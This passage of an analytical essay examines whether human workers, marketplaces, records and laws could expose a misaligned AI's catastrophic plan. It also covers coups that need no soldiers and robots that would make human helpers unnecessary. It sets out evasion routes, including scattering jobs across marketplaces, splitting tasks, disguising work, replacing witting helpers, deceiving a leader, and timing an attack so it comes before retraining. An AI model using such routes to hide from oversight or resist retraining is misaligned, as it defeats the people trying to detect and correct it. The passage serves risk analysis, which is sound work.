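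Ordinary fraud would also make catastrophic plans harder to detect. If a site with a million listings a year had the same mix of jobs, the seven rules would produce about 170,000 alerts. If one of them concerned part of a catastrophic plan, a moderator would probably treat it as one more fraud and delete the listing without calling anybody. The client could then post the job elsewhere, so a deleted listing, like a worker's refusal, stops a plan only if someone investigates.

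An AI system would hide its plan better by using several marketplaces. Suppose that two jobs look alarming only when seen together, and that the system assigns each job at random to one of four sites. The chance that both end up on the same site is 25 percent. If it takes three jobs to reveal the plan, the chance that one site has all of them is about 6 percent. To connect the jobs, the companies would have to share information about suspicious clients and find some way to recognise the same client under different names.

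A company that processes payments for several sites might be better placed to link a planner's jobs. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST article by a lawyer who signed up for RentAHuman, reports that the site pays through ordinary cards and bank transfers. In the Russian campaign, though, payment records have mostly helped after an arrest. Each extra site also requires another account, which gives someone another chance to ask who the client is. That chance may be small, since ARC's researchers used TaskRabbit under a false name and their transcript shows no sign that the company objected.

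RentAHuman has some automatic checks. It told the lawyer, who was signing up from Iran, that its jobs weren't available there. In December 2026, its home page listed more than 787,000 profiles and invited clients to check whether a worker was verified and to review proof of the work before paying. These features mainly protect clients. A check on who is hiring would do more to expose a dangerous plan.

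Older marketplaces give workers a way to report problems. Taskrabbit bans jobs that are unlawful or unreasonably risky in its *Community Standards Policy* and asks users to report safety incidents. Upwork invites reports of suspicious activity on its *Trust & Safety* page and can block accounts. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* points to a reporting link and allows the company to withhold funds. A link like this makes reporting much easier for someone with a vague worry, who might never call the police. Its effectiveness depends on what staff do with the reports, which can't be determined from a written policy.

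Some companies now divide tasks themselves. Сизов (2026), in *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів*, reports that Duckbill, a start-up, lets other companies' AI agents pass tasks to contract workers. Duckbill breaks each task into pieces small enough for an average adult to do reliably, then tracks what happens. Dividing work is therefore becoming a normal commercial practice, so workers have less reason to find an oddly small task strange. But Duckbill receives the task before dividing it, so its staff could notice a problem that none of the workers could see. An AI could prevent this by dividing its plan before submitting any of it.

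### Who is responsible if the worker is innocent

Krook, a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, argues that if neither the workers nor the marketplace notices a plan, nobody may be guilty, even if the police later trace one of the workers. Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a criminal act without knowing what makes it criminal is not guilty, and whoever used that person is guilty instead. Krook gives the example of Saunders, who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife.

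If an AI takes Saunders's place, there may be nobody to hold criminally responsible. The law treats the AI as software, which can't have a guilty mind. Its user may have asked only for something lawful, such as making money, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. The lawyer writing in JURIST makes a similar point about errands that each look harmless on their own, and adds that the marketplace may also avoid liability if its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what agents post.

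Krook measures the liability gap using five scenarios, each with a user, an AI, a developer and a hired worker, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in only one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine there is none. These counts make the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI itself, which can't be guilty in any scenario, and nothing suggests that the 20 outcomes are equally likely. But the gap is real in the case that matters most here, where a misaligned AI has an honest user and hires an unwitting worker.

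A worker's innocence helps the tripwire argument in one way, because a worker who has done nothing wrong can go to the police without confessing to anything. A worker who begins to suspect a crime faces more legal risk. According to Krook, someone who deliberately avoids asking questions may count as having a guilty mind under existing law. That gives the worker a reason to stop, and perhaps to report the job, as soon as something looks wrong.

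Krook wants workers to carry more responsibility. He thinks courts may come to expect them to take reasonable care that an AI isn't giving them illegal orders. Where the risks are common knowledge, he also proposes strict liability for workers and users, meaning they could be found guilty without proof of intent or carelessness.

A duty of reasonable care would probably make workers ask more questions before accepting a job, but most would ask their employer. The man on TaskRabbit asked the right question, and a court might well have decided that he had been careful enough. A worker who has received a plausible explanation may feel safe, legally as well as morally, and be less likely to mention the job to anyone else. The duty would be more useful if it required a check that didn't depend on the AI's answers, such as asking the marketplace to confirm which person or company was paying.

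Strict liability would probably reduce reporting. It might deter some people from taking odd jobs, but those who had already started a job that was part of a crime would be guilty whatever they had known, so going to the police would mean confessing. Careful workers might also leave these marketplaces, and the people who remained would be more desperate or less curious.

The same threat of prosecution could deprive investigators of their best witness. If a user hides behind a false identity, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook thinks they would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. He also points out that the AI may have told the worker something about who instructed it. A worker who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to delete those messages.

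This example uses invented numbers to show how these effects could combine. In the technician's case, 30 percent of technicians became suspicious and 20 percent of those reported the plan, so 6 percent of all technicians reported it. If liability made technicians more watchful and 40 percent became suspicious, but fear of prosecution meant that only 10 percent of those reported the plan, the overall share would fall to 4 percent. If 40 percent still became suspicious but the law exempted anyone who reported promptly, and this led 30 percent of them to report, the overall share would be 12 percent.

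The leniency programme for price-fixing cartels is a precedent for this kind of exemption, though Krook doesn't propose one. Unlike that programme, the exemption wouldn't depend on a race to confess, so it could work even on people who thought they were the only helper.

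## How much human labor a catastrophic plan would need

An AI that needed three human helpers to cause a catastrophe would be much less likely to be exposed by one of them than an AI that needed three thousand. Very few people have tried to estimate how many helpers a catastrophic plan would need. The number depends on the kind of catastrophe, how much each person would have to know, and which jobs machines could do instead.

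### Specialists, factory workers and soldiers

Some plans might need only a few people with rare skills. Only a small group within Aum Shinrikyo worked on its nerve gas, for example. People in such a group handle the dangerous material themselves, so a planner can't easily keep them ignorant. An AI could supply the expertise and leave people only the manual work, as in Yudkowsky's sketch, where one unwitting person does a simple laboratory step. Such helpers would be less likely to understand the plan, but would need more instruction and might make more mistakes.

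Other plans would need an industry. The RAND team that studied extinction considered nuclear war, a pandemic and deliberate global warming. According to the news site The Sociable, the warming scenario involves mass manufacturing of gases with an extreme heating effect. Making them would take factories, raw materials and transport, and therefore either a large workforce or a great deal of automation. Most of the workers would know only that they worked at a chemical plant, so each would have little to report. But the plant would be hard to hide from inspectors, neighbours and scientists who monitor the atmosphere.

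Seizing power requires people in particular positions, but sometimes surprisingly few. The full report behind *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, mentions coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only 10 in Ghana in 1981. These examples show how small a coup can be, but they don't show how many soldiers a typical one needs. The counts also leave out everyone who stood aside. The rest of an army may do nothing because it is afraid of bloodshed, unsure what is happening or convinced that the coup has popular support. These bystanders can't expose a plot they haven't heard of, but they can defeat it once it becomes public. In Gabon, French troops put the president back in office within days.

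An AI might also take over machines already in use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counts drones and self-driving cars as robots and warns that millions of them may be "a software update away" from serving an attacker, such as a hostile state or a misaligned AI. The attacker wouldn't have to recruit the robots' owners or tell them anything. This route needs almost no human labor, but it needs a security flaw that many robots share, and somebody may fix the flaw first.

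### What the published scenarios assume

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists human labor among about a dozen things that could help a misaligned AI gain power. He writes that an AI could obtain labor through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. How much human labor matters depends on the role people still have in the economy and on how much automated infrastructure the AI controls. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how many people an AI would need, but he notes that research and manufacturing can require conspicuous infrastructure, which makes secrecy harder. In a footnote, he adds that misaligned AIs might eventually operate in the open, with some human support or tolerance.

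AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast, describes an AI that relies on human workers until robots can replace them. In the version where the AI race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones to speed up military production. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries, and the AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, after robots have made human workers unnecessary.

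The forecast gives no figure for the workforce, though it must be enormous. Almost none of these workers could act as tripwires, because the government has approved the work and everybody knows an AI is in charge. The only secret is what the AI intends to do later, and no human knows it. A plan can therefore use a vast amount of labor without giving its workers anything to expose.

The forecast does include a leak in October 2027, before the zones exist, when a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo warning that the AI may be misaligned. After a public backlash and congressional subpoenas, a new oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. This outcome is a reasonable assumption, since the memo contains only circumstantial evidence and stopping would mean giving up a great deal, but a fictional vote isn't evidence that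 a real committee would do the same.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and gradually expands its power. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they deliberately made this phase slow and easy to follow. They could instead have had the company tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and then jumped to superintelligence. Their explanation doesn't include an estimate of how many people Sable would need, though the number would hardly matter if such a jump is possible.

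Sable also needs fewer human experts than a human plotter would. AI in Context, which made a video based on the book, describes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how Sable builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A human specialist in its place could have worked out what the research was for.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their story follows one arbitrary route among many that lead to the same outcome, so showing that this route needs too many people would not refute their argument. But the argument still depends on at least one route working with the labor an AI could secretly obtain, and asserting that many routes exist doesn't establish this. Lawfare's review of their book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among the questions it leaves open.

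The largest published estimates are of the labor an AI would need after its plan had succeeded. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could do without people in the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on. Cotra thinks a large AI population might at some stage get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee, though unsure of the figure, thinks it would take more like tens of millions of people because the remaining jobs would be scattered. If a mine in Chile has one task that robots can't do, somebody has to be there to do it.

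An AI that still depended on these people couldn't kill everyone without destroying itself, but it could take control and keep them working. By then there would be no secret plan left to expose, so they couldn't serve as tripwires. They could still go on strike, and Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece.

### A calculation with three kinds of helper

Since the scenarios give so few numbers, the example here uses invented ones. Suppose a plan needs 5 witting helpers who each have a 5 percent chance of exposing it, 50 people with suspicious tasks who each have a 0.5 percent chance, and 2,000 ordinary workers who each have a 0.01 percent chance. If they all act independently, the plan stays secret only if everyone in all three groups keeps quiet:

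P(exposure) = 1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.995⁵⁰ × 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.51

If each group were the only one involved, the helpers who know about the plan would have a 23 percent chance of exposing it, the people with suspicious tasks 22 percent, and the ordinary workers 18 percent. These chances are similar because the larger groups contain people who know less.

If each exposure has a 30 percent chance of leading to disruption in time, the chance that somebody stops the plan is about 19 percent. This is slightly more than 30 percent of 51 percent because a plan can be exposed more than once.

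The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Exposed | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 19% |
| Witting helpers expose the plan 2% of the time | 42% | 15% |
| The AI needs no witting helpers | 36% | 13% |
| The suspicious tasks look as ordinary as the other work | 37% | 13% |
| Robots replace all the ordinary workers | 40% | 14% |
| The plan needs 20,000 ordinary workers | 92% | 53% |
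| 60% of exposures lead to disruption in time | 51% | 34% |
| 3% of exposures lead to disruption in time | 51% | 2% |

Removing any one source of exposure still leaves the AI with at least a 36 percent chance of being exposed. But if the AI needed no witting helpers, made the suspicious tasks look ordinary and replaced the 2,000 workers with robots, that chance would fall to half a percent. Better AI would help with all three changes, so they could easily happen together.

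The result also depends heavily on the 0.01 percent figure for ordinary workers, which nobody has measured. The 1,500 leaks from the Manhattan Project would imply a figure about thirty times higher, which would make exposure almost certain. But most of those leaks were careless remarks, and few would have told a listener enough to act on. If only one in thirty did, the figure would again be 0.01 percent.

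A shared cover story matters most when the workforce is large. Suppose it silenced all the ordinary workers half of the time, but each worker's average chance of exposing the plan stayed the same. The chance that at least one of 2,000 workers would expose the plan would fall only from 18 to 16 percent, but for 20,000 workers it would fall from 86 to 49 percent. An AI that needs a huge workforce would therefore gain a lot from one convincing explanation, such as a government contract.

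### Ordinary work, speed and late discovery

Disguising suspicious work as ordinary business may require more people, such as accountants, cleaners and real customers for a front company. In the example, the disguise would still make the plan safer for the AI, because the additional people would hide the work of the 50 who might otherwise become suspicious. Even if it took 500 extra employees, each with a 0.01 percent chance of exposing the plan, the total chance of exposure would fall from 51 percent to 40 percent.

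A faster plan gives the authorities less time to respond to a report. Davidson and his co-authors expect that AI could eventually do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Construction is harder to speed up. AI 2027 assumes that a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would take about a year to double in size if it had to supply itself. At that rate, growing from a thousand robots to a million would take about ten years. In the forecast, the AI gets its robots much sooner because it converts existing factories and trades with the human economy. This requires the consent of many governments and companies, so the AI gives up hiding the factories in order to build faster.

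Exposure may also come too late to help. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to the RAND study that an AI would be in no hurry, because once people had lost control they would probably never regain it. After that, the AI would no longer have to hide. In AI 2027, people probably lose their last real chance of keeping control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. A worker who discovered the AI's intentions during that time could tell the whole world without stopping the attack.

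This reply weakens RAND's requirement that an AI hide its actions until humanity is extinct. But it doesn't address how the AI gets control, which is when helpers are most useful as tripwires. Carlsmith's examples suggest that a warning can quickly lose its value. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but getting rid of the AI could be very difficult once it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

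### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove one of the oldest checks on power, which is that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers who can refuse. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to be loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. If AI systems and robots replaced the people a leader depends on, the leader would no longer need their cooperation.

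The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might get the military to deploy robots that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems then build into the next generation and eventually into weapons. A person with exclusive access to the best hacking tools might seize robots that the military already uses. Or a small group might secretly build its own force. Today, assembling a private army takes so many people and so much time that others would notice and stop it, but machines could do both the design and the manufacturing.

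A coup of this kind wouldn't require a fully automated army, since small forces have sometimes been enough when others didn't intervene. In one of the report's scenarios, which involves no robots, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell everybody that the coup already has broad military support. The plotters don't need the officers' help as long as the officers believe that resistance is pointless.

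The report is mainly about people who use AI to take power, but it also considers a leader whose AI systems are secretly misaligned and later take power for themselves. Such a leader would be unusually useful to the AI. They would know about the coup but not about the AI's own aims, and they would have a strong reason to keep the coup secret and the authority to silence suspicious subordinates. The AI might need to deceive only the leader, who could then recruit others.

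Automating an army would involve many people, such as generals, procurement officers and inspectors. They would be asked only to approve equipment, not to join a plot, so they could report a security concern but not a crime. According to the report, militaries will probably be cautious, but competition or a crisis could lead them to deploy systems without adequate safeguards.

They also propose restoring the old check by training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They want governments to buy military AI from several companies and ensure that nobody controls enough of it to seize power alone. If this worked, AI systems could be better tripwires than soldiers, whom a plotter can bribe or coerce by threatening their families. The proposal would help less against misaligned AI if the systems shared the same fault, as in Christiano's scenario, where each expects the others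 to join in.

### What robots can do now

Most current AI systems don't control machinery. In that sense, as Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson wrote when announcing a new robot safety group, digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". This is becoming less true as researchers begin to train robots on text, images and other data, much as they train language models. Vermeer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many problems remained before this would be practical, but that a generally capable robot could plausibly appear in the near future.

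To replace a technician, a robot would have to be very reliable. Suppose a job has five steps and the robot has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each. It will finish the job without a mistake only 8 percent of the time. If it can try each step up to three times, the figure rises to 72 percent, but some mistakes break the equipment or spill the chemicals, which can prevent another try.

Robots do better at narrower work. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee says that for most tasks a simpler machine can already do about 90 percent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid. A person does the rest, such as setting a box of parts beside the machine. Even a small failure rate can keep people involved. If a robot handled a thousand parts a day and dropped 2 percent of them, somebody would have to deal with 20 failures daily unless the robot could correct its own mistakes.

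Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects software is the main limitation, and notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year. Lee is more worried about their hands, energy use and need for repairs. He gives the example of Starship, whose simple delivery robots worked well six years ago but still aren't everywhere. If Lee is right, better software alone won't be enough, because a robot that needs a factory repair every week costs too much to use. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to do without people entirely within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

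Robots could also become cheaper quickly. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. A low price would make robots common in ordinary businesses, so buying a hundred would attract no attention.

Full independence from people matters for a plan to cause extinction, but robots could help an AI avoid exposure much earlier, depending on which jobs they take first. Robots are now best at repetitive factory work, the kind done by the 2,000 ordinary workers in the example. Replacing those workers lowers the chance of exposure only from 51 to 40 percent. The remaining people would install unusual equipment and deal with unexpected faults, and they see the most. However, with fewer people to manage, the AI could choose them more carefully and pay them much more.

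### Records, and the cost of failing

Robots wouldn't report a plan out of guilt, but using them can still leave evidence. Someone has to make and sell them, and the seller may keep records of where they go and what they do. Whether people or robots do the work, a plan also needs electricity, specialist equipment and materials, and buying these creates invoices, customs declarations and bank transfers. Carlsmith notes that a modern semiconductor factory costs billions of dollars, and new technology may also require laboratories and physical experiments. Fodor objects that new weapons need years of testing. That testing could also expose the plan, since a failed test can leave debris, contamination or an insurance claim.

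A supplier's automatic check can stop an order without anyone having to be curious or brave. If such checks had a 10 percent chance of stopping the plan in the example, independently of what the helpers did, the total chance of stopping it would rise from 19 to 27 percent. The checks would also still work after robots had replaced the workers.

The historical evidence on using records to detect plots is discouraging. Stockpiles never provided the first clue in the American terrorist plots that Strom and colleagues studied, and payment records have mostly helped European investigators after an arrest. To detect a plot from records, someone has to know what pattern to look for. An AI might also falsify digital records, or be the system that a company uses to check them. Physical measurements, such as soil samples or electricity meter readings, are harder to falsify remotely.

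A failed attempt could warn everyone at once. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans on some automated systems, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Vermeer and colleagues expect that a large attack by robots would destroy people's trust in them and prompt a massive search for the security failures behind it. The Russian handlers could send another crew after a failed arson attack, but people might switch off the machines an AI needed for a second attempt. If taking power required five plans like the one in the example, and stopping any of them revealed the rest, the AI would complete all five 35 percent of the time.

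Carlsmith also gives reasons why warnings may not be enough. Developers might respond to a lie with training that teaches the system to tell only lies they can't detect. Some companies might continue anyway because they expect large profits or think the risk is small. More capable systems can also better predict which attempts people would discover, so there may be fewer warnings just as the systems become more dangerous. A period without warnings could mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the AI had learned not to try yet.

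An AI that expected its human helpers to expose it would have a reason to wait until cheap robots or automated armies reduced its need for them. But it might not be able to wait that long, because its developers could retrain it or replace it with a system that has different goals.
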